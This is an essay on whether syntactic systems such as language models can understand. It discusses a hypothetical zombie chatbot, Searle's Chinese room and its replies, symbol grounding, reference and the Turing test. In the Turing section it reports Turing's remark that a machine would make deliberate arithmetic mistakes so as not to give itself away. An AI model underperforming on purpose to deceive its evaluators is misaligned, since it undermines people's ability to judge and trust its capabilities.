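# Task Performance and the Attribution of Understanding to Syntactic Systems

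## The question and the terms it uses

Since the first computers were built, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine can understand anything or can only behave as if it does. A program processes symbols by their form, regardless of meaning, and a computer may well do this without experiencing anything. For a long time, computers also could not do as much as people. The question is harder for a program that can do everything a person can, at least as well, but experiences nothing. Would it understand as much as the person and be as good a knower?

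Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, describe such a program, a chatbot they call Z. Z runs on computer hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. It is open-source, so anyone can inspect its code, its training data, its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and everything else about how it works. It excels on all language-processing benchmarks (standard tests) and will excel on any future test. It also seems to have no subjective experience. Part of this supposition is no longer hypothetical, since AI systems in 2026 match or beat people on many tests. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites a system that answered questions about the scientific literature more precisely than PhD-level experts did.

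### Two definitions and two verdicts

Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands, and they do not think there is one correct answer. They claim that researchers who disagree about whether language models understand text are using different definitions of understanding, which differ over whether consciousness is required. A system has functional understanding of a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It has conscious understanding of the task if it meets that condition and is also conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. In the story, Z performs every task at least as well as a human expert, so it has functional understanding of them all, but it has no conscious understanding if it really has no subjective experience. Two people who agree on every fact about Z could therefore still disagree about whether it understands, because they use different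 definitions.

Goldstein and Stanovsky cite earlier writers for both definitions. For the functional definition, they cite the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as rightly as we credit a human speaker, however different its internal workings were. They add that chess engines, which now beat every human player, functionally understand chess, and that language models may have reached the same point in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the conscious definition, they cite Geoffrey Jefferson, who wrote in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Alan Turing later quoted and answered this passage.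 They also group John Searle's Chinese room with this definition. It is a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read.

The definitions are cruder than they look. The bar for functional understanding is an expert's performance, so a club chess player who can explain why a sacrifice works does not functionally understand chess, and since conscious understanding includes the functional kind, he does not consciously understand it either. Most people would say that he understands it fairly well. The definitions suit a question about a top performer and have little to offer on degrees. (Lin uses "functional understanding" more loosely, for the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and on that usage the club player would probably qualify.)

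The conscious definition also has a gap, because it requires the system to have experience but does not require that experience to be related to the task. A machine that translated perfectly and felt only a faint warmth would count as consciously understanding translation. Philosophers who think that understanding consists partly in consciously grasping what a sentence or an explanation says require much more.

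Some readers will reject the choice because Z may be inconceivable. If consciousness contributes to understanding, nothing could pass every test without it. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that this fits the view that consciousness is a prerequisite for understanding, and adds that functional understanding requires it too. The reply seems right, but if nothing can perform that well without experience, the two definitions apply to the same systems at the top level of performance, and Z cannot be used to distinguish them. The claim that such performance requires consciousness would also have to exempt some tasks, unless one is willing to say that chess engines are conscious. Readers may also reject the choice because Z's understanding may depend on how it produces its answers, such as by reasoning or by looking them up, and neither definition mentions mechanism.

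### The basic terms

Z is supposed to work by form alone and to experience nothing, two suppositions that are easily confused. The first makes it a syntactic system, one whose operations depend only on the form of its symbols or states, not on what they mean. A pocket calculator is an example. When it adds 17 and 25, it transforms electrical patterns according to rules for those patterns, and it would do the same whether the numbers counted sheep or euros.

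The idea comes from formal logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains. A logician can state a rule of inference purely in terms of shapes: given a line of the form "P" and a line of the form "if P then Q", write down "Q". A clerk who doesn't know what the lines mean can apply the rule by matching marks on paper, and if the first two lines are true, so is the one he writes. Well-chosen rules therefore give results that fit the meaning of the symbols, although no step depends on that meaning. Neural networks, including those behind language models, work on numbers passed between connected nodes rather than lines of logic, and many researchers who use them to model the mind would hesitate to call those numbers symbols. Most of these researchers still accept that the computation is insensitive to meaning, and that insensitivity is enough to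 make such a network a syntactic system.

Calling a system syntactic means that it processes symbols by their form rather than their meaning. The symbols may still have meanings, and the human mind may itself be such a system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held both that the mind is a "syntactic engine" and that its inner symbols have meanings. His view is still disputed.

Task performance is how well a system's outputs meet the standard of success for a task, as when a pupil gets eighteen out of twenty sums right. Competence is the underlying capacity, which a performance may or may not reflect. A pupil with a headache may get half the sums wrong despite knowing how to do them, while another who cannot do them may get them all right by copying from a neighbour.

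Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. Someone who walks past a café and smells roasting coffee has an experience, whereas few people suppose that a gas sensor detecting the same vapour experiences anything. Phenomenal consciousness is broader than the feeling of understanding, the "aha" that sometimes comes with solving a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. For instance, people often feel sure that they understand how pedals drive a bicycle but turn out to be wrong. Someone can hold that understanding requires consciousness without holding that it requires the "aha".

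In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly as a conscious one does but has no experience. It would cry out if it stepped on a nail, but it would feel no pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* sets out a stricter sense, in which a zombie is also physically identical to a human being. Philosophers use the strict zombie to argue against physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. Many physicalists answer that such a being is impossible.

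Z is a much less demanding idea than a strict zombie. It has computer hardware instead of a brain, and many physicalists accept that something that only behaved like a person, or only had the same functional organisation, might lack experience. Someone can therefore think strict zombies are impossible and still take Z seriously. Z also behaves differently from people, since it outperforms them, whereas a zombie would make the same mistakes as its conscious twin.

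A system's epistemic standing is how well placed it is as a knower, measured by the epistemic goods it has: true belief, justification and anything else that makes a thinker better off as a knower. Suppose two commuters correctly believe that the train leaves at 8.15, but one has checked the timetable and the other has guessed. They will reach the platform at the same time, but the one who checked has better epistemic standing because that belief is justified.

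### Three questions

People who ask whether Z understands may be asking any of three questions. The constitutive question is whether understanding is nothing more than performing well. The evidential question is whether good performance is a reason to attribute understanding. The comparative question is whether a system that performed as well as a person but had no conscious experience would be an equally good knower.

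One can answer yes to the evidential question and no to the constitutive one. A chemistry teacher might examine a student aloud for an hour, hear good answers throughout, and reasonably conclude that she understands the reactions. If he then learns that a friend was feeding her the answers through an earpiece, he will withdraw his conclusion, although her answers are no worse than they were. Her performance was evidence of understanding, but it misled him. If performing well had constituted understanding, he would have had no reason to withdraw his conclusion.

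The example separates the two questions, but it does not refute those who answer yes to both. They can reply that performance has to be judged on every test, not just one, and that the student would have failed a test without the earpiece. Z is a harder case for their opponents because it never fails, so anyone who denies that Z understands has to name something other than performance that it lacks.

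Behaviourism is the best-known view on which the answer to the constitutive question is yes. On this view, having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalism, which has far more supporters, adds the causal relations among a system's internal states, so a functionalist can say that performance is not enough without appealing to experience. Turing's proposal fits neither answer very well, because he was not trying to say what thinking consists in. He thought the question of whether a computer could think was hopelessly vague, and wanted to replace it with the question of whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation.

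The constitutive and evidential questions are easy to confuse, and Goldstein and Stanovsky move from one to the other. They introduce the functional approach as the view that one can infer understanding from performance, which answers the evidential question. They then define functional understanding as expert-level performance, which answers the constitutive one. An inference from performance can be wrong, as the teacher's was, but under this definition no inference is needed because the performance is the understanding. The passage from Dummett can be read either way, because it concerns what one has the right to attribute to a robot and does not state that knowing a language consists in behaving like a speaker.

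Whether performance is evidence of understanding also depends on what else one knows. If someone accepts the conscious definition and is told that Z has no experience, no further test result can count as evidence that Z understands. The same person might reasonably give some weight to the performance of an unfamiliar chatbot that she has been told nothing about.

The comparative question has its own literature. Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, asks what a person who became a zombie would lose besides experience, and in particular what would happen to their capacities to represent, reason and know. He separates this from the question of what makes life worth living. Presumably nobody would choose to become a zombie, even if guaranteed that their conduct would not change, but that reluctance may show only that experience is precious, not that a zombie knows less. Kriegel, in *Phenomenal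 Grounds of Epistemic Value*, imagines a world that looks just like ours from outside but contains no experience, and asks how much of what is epistemically valuable survives there, taking the epistemic goods one at a time.

Answering the constitutive question does not settle whether Z is a poorer knower. Someone could grant that Z understands everything it is tested on and still think it a poorer knower because it lacks some other epistemic good. Someone else could decline to say that Z "understands" without thinking it any worse as a knower for that.

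### Understanding a language, a reason and a subject

The word "understand" takes several kinds of object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes linguistic understanding, which is competence with words and their meanings, from understanding why something is so and from understanding a subject matter, which philosophers call "objectual" understanding. It also lists understanding that something is so, such as that the meeting is at two, but this often seems to be little more than knowing it.

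A house fire shows the differences. Suppose that faulty wiring burned a house down and a neighbour tells the owner that an arsonist did it. The owner understands the neighbour's sentence even though it is false. But if he believes it, most philosophers would say that he does not understand why his house burned down, because he has the cause wrong. Once an electrician tells him about the wiring, he understands why, at least to some degree, though he may still know almost nothing about electricity.

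Understanding a subject requires more, because a person has to see how its parts depend on one another. A student can memorise many facts from a textbook and understand very little, while a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one. Such understanding comes in degrees and seems compatible with some error. Experts have false beliefs about minor points in their fields, and people still consider them experts. The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and holds that someone can have some understanding even when a central belief is false. Her example is a second-grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. This is not strictly true, but it shows a better grasp of evolution than thinking that humans did not evolve.

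Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that understanding why and understanding a subject are not reducible to one another. If he is right, deciding whether Z has one does not settle whether it has the other, and deciding whether Z understands a language settles neither. Goldstein and Stanovsky's definitions do not distinguish these types of understanding, because they apply to any task, and the tasks in their paper range from reading comprehension to Go. The man in the Chinese room is supposed not to understand a language, whereas the question about a chess engine is whether it understands a subject. Somebody may grant that the engine understands chess without holding that it understands any language.

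## Whether manipulating symbols can amount to understanding

The best-known argument that a syntactic system cannot understand a language is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle had in mind programs like the one Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written, which answered questions about short stories by drawing on stored information about what usually happens in places such as restaurants. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he did not, and Schank's program could give answers of the same kind. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories, a position Searle called strong AI. He had no objection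 to weak AI, his name for using computers as a tool to study the mind.

### The room

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first, then a third with more rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to send back. He can follow all the rules because they identify each symbol by its shape. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions", or that they call his rules "a program" and the symbols he sends back "answers".

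After a while, the man in Searle's Chinese room gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

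Searle therefore grants his opponents that the program performs perfectly, so a better program would not weaken his argument. If the man followed the rules for a program like Z, he would produce better answers than any expert and still not know what they were about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions Robert Damper's 2001 objection that a program able to pass as a Chinese speaker was so remote as to be science fiction, an objection that is now much weaker.

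Searle also means his argument to cover more than crude programs such as lookup tables. He thinks a person could carry out any program's formal method without understanding. He says explicitly that his point is not that two machines can give the same answers by different methods.

The idea of a person carrying out a program was not new. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. In a 1961 short story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a Portuguese sentence, and the main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

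### The argument in premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument from the room as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which does not mention the room:

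1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantic content.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

A mental content is what a thought is about, such as a hamburger. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality". If syntax is not constitutive of content, thinking about a hamburger does not consist in processing symbols by their shapes. If syntax is not sufficient for content, that processing could occur without any thought about a hamburger.

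The premise that programs are purely formal is true if a program is a set of instructions. Someone can write the instructions down without saying what the symbols stand for or what kind of machine will follow them. But instructions do nothing until something carries them out, and as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out, a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. If anything in a computer understands, it is presumably the running machine or something it produces, and a running machine has many properties besides its program.

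Few philosophers deny that human minds have contents, but they disagree about what this involves. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of genuine mental states from the derived intentionality of a written sentence, which is about something only because people interpret it. He thinks a computer's states have only the derived kind. Dennett replies that all intentionality is derived. On his view, crediting anyone with beliefs, including oneself, is a useful way of predicting behaviour. He can therefore accept that human minds have contents, but not that this distinguishes people from computers.

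Searle's argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. This seems plainly right in formal logic, where the rules work only on the shapes of symbols and the logician has to supply an interpretation separately. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that this does not carry over to computers, whose symbols may well have meanings that the program does not mention. (A bank can identify a note by its serial number without mentioning its value, and the note still has that value.) Another philosopher, Tim Crane, thinks the claim is correct but that Searle begs the question by using it, since advocates of strong AI hold that thinking just is formal symbol manipulation. The general argument therefore needs support from the Chinese room thought experiment, and most of the replies are attempts to show that the experiment does not provide it.

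### The system and the virtual mind

The first reply, which Searle attributes to Berkeley, is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and even leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in the system understands it.

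The conclusion does not follow, because people lack many properties that parts of them have. The philosopher Jack Copeland suggests that parts of the brain solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the program would not become the system. The case would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head and the English speaker unaware of what the Chinese speaker meant.

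Searle gives two further answers to the systems reply. First, he says that the part of him that handles English knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. Second, he thinks the reply implies that too many things understand. His stomach also processes information at some level of description, but nobody credits it with understanding. Defenders of the systems reply can answer that the Chinese system, unlike a stomach, will explain what a hamburger is when asked in Chinese. But this answer appeals to performance, and Searle argues that good performance is not enough for understanding.

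The debate has stalled because neither side accepts the other's evidence. Searle relies on what the man knows about himself, and his critics on what the system can do. He accuses them of begging the question, since he is disputing whether performance is an adequate test of understanding. They can accuse him of the same, because they never claimed that the man understood.

According to the virtual-mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested in 1980, the running program creates a new agent, and any understanding belongs to that agent rather than to the man or to the man together with his papers. Similarly, one games console can run two characters who know different things. Cole defends the idea by imagining the conversation in more detail. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle or express his beliefs.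 The program might also answer questions in Korean, drawing on different memories and denying that it knows any Chinese. The behaviour would then suggest two minds, and since they would have incompatible properties, neither could be the man's.

The virtual mind reply weakens Searle's Chinese room argument. The argument's first premise assumes that strong AI attributes understanding to whatever runs the program. If advocates of strong AI claim only that running the program creates an understanding of Chinese in some agent, Searle's failure to understand does not contradict them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin judged that Searle had not adequately answered this point. However, the reply gives little reason to think that the virtual agent exists. A novelist can also write two characters with incompatible memories, and neither of them understands anything. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very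 implausible that a person's rule-following could produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on the person's own consciousness. Defenders of the reply do not share this intuition.

### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics concede that the program in the room produces no understanding and change the example. The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see and act. Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he does not know this and is still only manipulating symbols.

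Searle observes that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that understanding is more than formal symbol manipulation, and some, including Crane, say so openly. The two sides still disagree about whether causal connections with the world could give symbols their meaning. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had tested only one connection, which runs through a little man in the robot's head, and that its failure does not show that every other connection would fail. Many philosophers also accept externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on connections outside the speaker's head, including ones the speaker is unaware of. On that view, the man's ignorance of the camera does not settle what the symbols refer to. Searle rejected externalism, but the thought experiment gives externalists no new reason to reject it.

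In the brain-simulator reply, a program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story. According to this reply, if the machine does not understand the story, neither does the speaker. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man turns valves according to a book of rules, each connection corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons), and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

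As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this answer relies mainly on the intuition that plumbing does not understand, whereas in the original room Searle could say that he himself did not understand. Intuitions about huge, slow systems may be unreliable. Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point with the case of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. This false conclusion may look compelling to someone who does not know how rapidly the waves would have to oscillate. Cole reverses the intuition by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that their combined activity could amount to understanding English, and they would be wrong.

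The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a case in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. The person keeps talking as before. If Searle is right that the formal pattern is not enough, the person might at some point stop meaning anything by the words, and nobody else could tell when. This is strange but not contradictory. Searle could say that the chips lack some power that the cells had, and he regards it as an empirical question which materials have that power, like whether a chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But a chemist can measure what photosynthesis produces, while in Pylyshyn's case the behaviour stays the same by design and the two sides have agreed on nothing else to measure. The disagreement will probably continue until someone can say which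 properties of the brain matter and why.

Searle's position also leaves a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so if mere symbol processing could produce exactly the same behaviour as real understanding, selection could not favour understanding over symbol processing. Searle could reply that evolution was limited to the mechanisms available, and that in animals the mechanism that produced the useful behaviour also produced understanding. This reply is coherent, but it implies that we might have done equally well without understanding.

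### Whether a computer is purely syntactic

These exchanges mostly assume that a computer manipulates symbols. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), an address given about ten years after Searle's original paper, argued that this was a mistake. An object has its mass whether or not anyone observes it, Searle argued, but no physical state is a 0 or a 1 in itself. Engineers assign the 1 to one voltage and the 0 to another, and in principle they could use cogs, water or trained pigeons instead. In Searle's summary, the Chinese room showed that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and the new argument showed that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

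John Searle argued that the standard definition of computation implies that everything computes, since a thing counts as computing whenever someone can assign the right symbols to its states. By that definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's formal structure.

David Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland replied that the wall was not running WordStar. When a computer runs a word processor, a different keystroke would have produced a different letter, and the program describes these possible changes as well as the actual ones, but nothing comparable is true of the wall. Searle had expected this reply and allowed that a tighter definition, which required causal relations among the states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought that the choice of symbols would still depend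 on an observer. Rey disagrees, because a property such as being a kidney can be real even if physics has no word for it.

If Searle is right, Z is a syntactic system only in relation to people who describe it that way. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. Apart from anyone's description, Z's hardware is a physical object with changing voltages, and we cannot infer what such an object can do from the claim that syntax is not sufficient for meaning.

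Chalmers makes a related point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because a cook following a recipe acts on real ingredients. A computer running a program likewise goes through physical changes, each causing the next, and it can have properties that no written program has.

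The parody shows that a machine need not be purely formal just because the program it runs is. It does not show that running a program could produce understanding, and Searle's 1980 paper already contained the materials for an answer. A cake is crumbly partly because of the flour and butter. The same program can run on silicon or water pipes, so whatever the silicon contributes is not due to the program. Chalmers can reply that some properties depend only on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. The real disagreement is over whether understanding is such a property, and neither the Chinese room nor the cake parody settles it. If it is, a perfect simulation of an understanding mind would itself understand. If understanding is more like wetness, the simulation would not understand, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet.

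### Neural networks in the room

Schank's program used information about restaurants that people had written into it. A neural network such as a language model learns from training, and some critics think this lets networks escape Searle's argument. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the system in the room did not understand Chinese, but they held that it used the wrong kind of computation. On their view, the brain transforms long lists of numbers rather than applying rules to sentence-like symbols. The philosopher Andy Clark likewise thought Searle was right about Schank's program but wrong to extend the point to networks.

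The difference matters less to the thought experiment than it may seem, because a trained network running on a digital computer performs arithmetic, which a man can also do. He could use a table to turn each Chinese character into a list of numbers, multiply and add these with the weights in the order his instructions gave, and use another table to turn the result back into a character. His rules would concern numbers instead of Chinese grammar or restaurants, but he would learn no Chinese from following them. Copeland points to a mathematical result that no standard computer can simulate certain idealised networks, whose weights are real numbers of unlimited precision. Language models on digital hardware do not have such weights, so this exception does not apply to them.

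If each character took a hundred billion multiplications and the man did one a second, he would need more than three thousand years to write a single character. Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it cannot look after itself. Maudlin argues that slowness does not rule out thought, since meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, even if Dennett is right about practical intelligence.

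Networks make one of Searle's claims harder to defend. He said any intentionality a computer appears to have is solely in the minds of its programmers and users. This fits Schank's program fairly well because its programmers knew what they had put into it. But a language model's programmers didn't write most of what is stored in its weights. The model learned it from enormous amounts of text that other people wrote about the world, and that history may affect whether the model's words have meaning.

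### Meaning from relations among symbols

One proposal is that a symbol's relations to other symbols are enough to give it meaning. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, defends this view in "Semantics as Syntax", published in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017). Searle once asked whether anyone would say outright that syntax suffices for semantics, and Rapaport says that it does. He holds that the right kind of symbol manipulation is enough for a computer to understand natural language.

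His argument depends on a broad definition of syntax as the study of the properties of marks and the relations among them. Semantics seems to need more, because it relates marks to something else that gives them meaning. But if a concept gives a word its meaning for a thinker, and that concept is itself a mark inside the system, then the link between them is a relation between two marks in the same system. That makes it syntactic by definition. The concept gets its content from its links to other concepts. A system's concept of a kiwi, for example, might be linked to its concepts of a bird and of being flightless.

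Rapaport illustrates pure syntax with a list of marks, such as A1, A2, F0 and F3, and rules for combining them and for deriving some strings from others. A reader can work out from the rules that F0(F0(A100)) is a permitted string without knowing what any of it means. But a logician who studies the rules for deriving strings will notice that F0 behaves exactly like "not" and F3 exactly like "if". One might say that these marks mean "not" and "if" because of how the rules relate them to other marks. The rules don't narrow down the meaning of A1 in this way, so it could stand for "snow is white" or any other sentence.

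Many words may lie between these extremes. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), reports that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a view of this kind for language models. Human concepts such as justice, prime number and quark do not come directly from perception either, and text contains much information about how they are related. Text also contains information about perceptible things. According to the textbook, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-only models arrange colour words in a pattern that matches how people perceive colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small text grid. The model could then apply direction words that were not in the examples, even when they rotated the grid, but it failed when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions.

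The main objection is that the relations among symbols do not determine what the symbols are about. In the rotated grid, for example, the pattern among "north", "south", "east" and "west" is the same however one turns it, and the model needed examples to tell which way was which. Similarly, a complete map of the relations among words might fit more than one set of things.

Rapaport's broad definition of syntax also makes it less clear that he and Searle disagree. On his account, any set of objects with properties and relations has a syntax, including the world itself, so the relation between the word "hamburger" and actual hamburgers could count as syntactic. Searle uses the term much more narrowly, for the shapes of symbols and the rules for processing them. He could accept part of Rapaport's claim if it covers relations to actual hamburgers, but if it covers only relations among symbols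 inside the machine, the objection about what those symbols refer to still stands.

### Meaning from contact with the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that some symbols have to connect with things that are not symbols. In 1990 he compared a purely symbolic system to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary without knowing any Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called the question of how symbols could get out of this circle the symbol-grounding problem, and he believes the answer involves capacities to sense things and act on them. In *Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (2005), Harnad takes the room to show that cognition cannot be just computation, which leaves open that it is computation plus something else.

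Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, as retold by van Duijn and colleagues, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually starts impersonating one of the islanders. It does well at small talk, but when the other islander asks for help defending herself against a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

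Unlike the man in the room, the octopus eventually fails, which makes the example more persuasive but less useful for the question about Z. The octopus's failure suggests that it lacked something, but Z would give excellent advice about bears. To apply the argument to Z, Bender and Koller would have to say that Z's excellent advice was meaningless to Z, and the story of an octopus that gives bad advice does not support that. They would need Harnad's dictionary or Searle's room instead. The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model may have read thousands of accounts of bear attacks. More text would not give the octopus what Bender and Koller mean by access to bears, but it might prevent the failure that makes their example convincing.

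Searle makes the main objection to the claim that grounding is enough for meaning. A camera sends a computer more data, and the computer processes the data by its form, just as it processes words. If symbols alone cannot produce understanding, Searle sees no reason why symbols from a camera should. Harnad partly agrees, since he thinks that a robot whose symbols were connected to the world might still lack the feeling of understanding. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain why a signal's causal history matters if the system processes the signal the same way regardless. Externalists answer that reference depends on that history, not on anything the system can detect about it.

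The dictionary argument also seems to demand too much if it requires speakers to have had contact with everything their words refer to, since people talk sensibly about quarks and distant galaxies. But Harnad can require only that a few words connect with perception and that the rest get their meaning through them. A text-only model still fails this weaker requirement, because none of its words connect with perception.

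Many current systems work with more than text. van Duijn and colleagues point out that some models receive images and sound, and that a model that can act on a computer may delete a file and then be unable to open it. Such a model gets feedback from the world on its use of words like "file" and "delete", and they think this weakens a premise of the octopus argument. They add that most of this feedback reaches the model as text, and that as far as they know nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how the model represents what it talks about. Researchers remain divided even about models trained only on text. In a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, about half agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

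### Meaning from a language community

Words can refer to things the speaker has had no contact with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer even if it has only received strings of text, because those strings have a history connecting them to the world. In their example, Lucy has had no causal contact with the mathematician Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to Peano when she uses his name, because she acquired it from people who used it to refer to him. If a language model belongs to the same linguistic community, its use of the name may refer to him too.

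This offers an answer to Harnad's dictionary problem, since some of the people who wrote the text had seen bears and hamburgers. It also explains how a system could refer to the right things even if the relations among its symbols fit several sets of things equally well.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the main objection. It accepts the externalist premise but holds that speakers' intentions help fix reference. If Lucy names her cat Peano, "Peano is asleep" is about the cat when she intends to talk about the cat. To talk about the mathematician, she presumably has to intend to use the name as other people do. If language models have no intentions, they may produce the name without inheriting its reference. But whether they have intentions is disputed, and someone who thinks Z understands will probably think it has intentions too.

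Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring is not the same as understanding. Lucy refers to Peano but knows almost nothing about him. On a generous version of their view, the man in the Chinese room might also write a word that refers to hamburgers without knowing that it does. A photograph is about the person it depicts but understands nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the words may refer. This challenges Searle's statement that a computer's symbols do not symbolise anything, but it leaves open his claim that the computer does not know what they symbolise.

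### What the argument would prove

If the Chinese room argument is sound, a system can answer every question as well as a native speaker without understanding the language. Good performance would then not guarantee understanding, so understanding could not consist in performing well. The system might still have functional understanding in Goldstein and Stanovsky's sense. Searle would reply that he means the kind of understanding he has of English, not functional understanding.

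The argument would not show that performance is worthless as evidence, any more than the student with the earpiece shows that oral exams are worthless. The room is an imagined case, so it cannot establish how often excellent performance occurs without understanding.

Searle accepts that performance can be evidence. Some critics combined the earlier replies and described a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves indistinguishably from a person. He agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute mental states to the robot if we knew nothing more about it, but said we should withdraw the attribution once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. When critics asked how we know that other people understand, he similarly replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

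Whether we should withdraw the attribution is less clear than he suggests. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, which does not imply that it prevents understanding. He even says that humans can think and that we run any number of programs, in the sense that we fit them under some description. Learning that the robot runs a program would therefore not by itself show that it lacks understanding.

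Searle withdraws the attribution because we would no longer need mental states to explain what the robot does. But a complete account of someone's neurons might explain her movements without mentioning her thoughts, and we would not conclude that she had none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has similarly argued that Searle's reasoning could be turned against human brains, which work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle can answer that each of us knows from our own case that a brain can produce understanding, whereas nobody has such knowledge about a computer. This may be a good reason to trust a person's performance more than Z's. But it depends on what we already know about brains and computers, and someone could accept it without accepting anything Searle says about the room.

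## Understanding as an ability that performance displays

People judge what others understand by what they say and do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued for judging machines in much the same way. He began with a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in a separate room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, a machine competes against a person and both claim to be human.

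The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving an answer that is off by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. He also concedes that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly at the game for that reason. Failure would therefore be little evidence that a machine can't think, and he was mainly interested in what we should say about a machine that succeeded.

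### Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply

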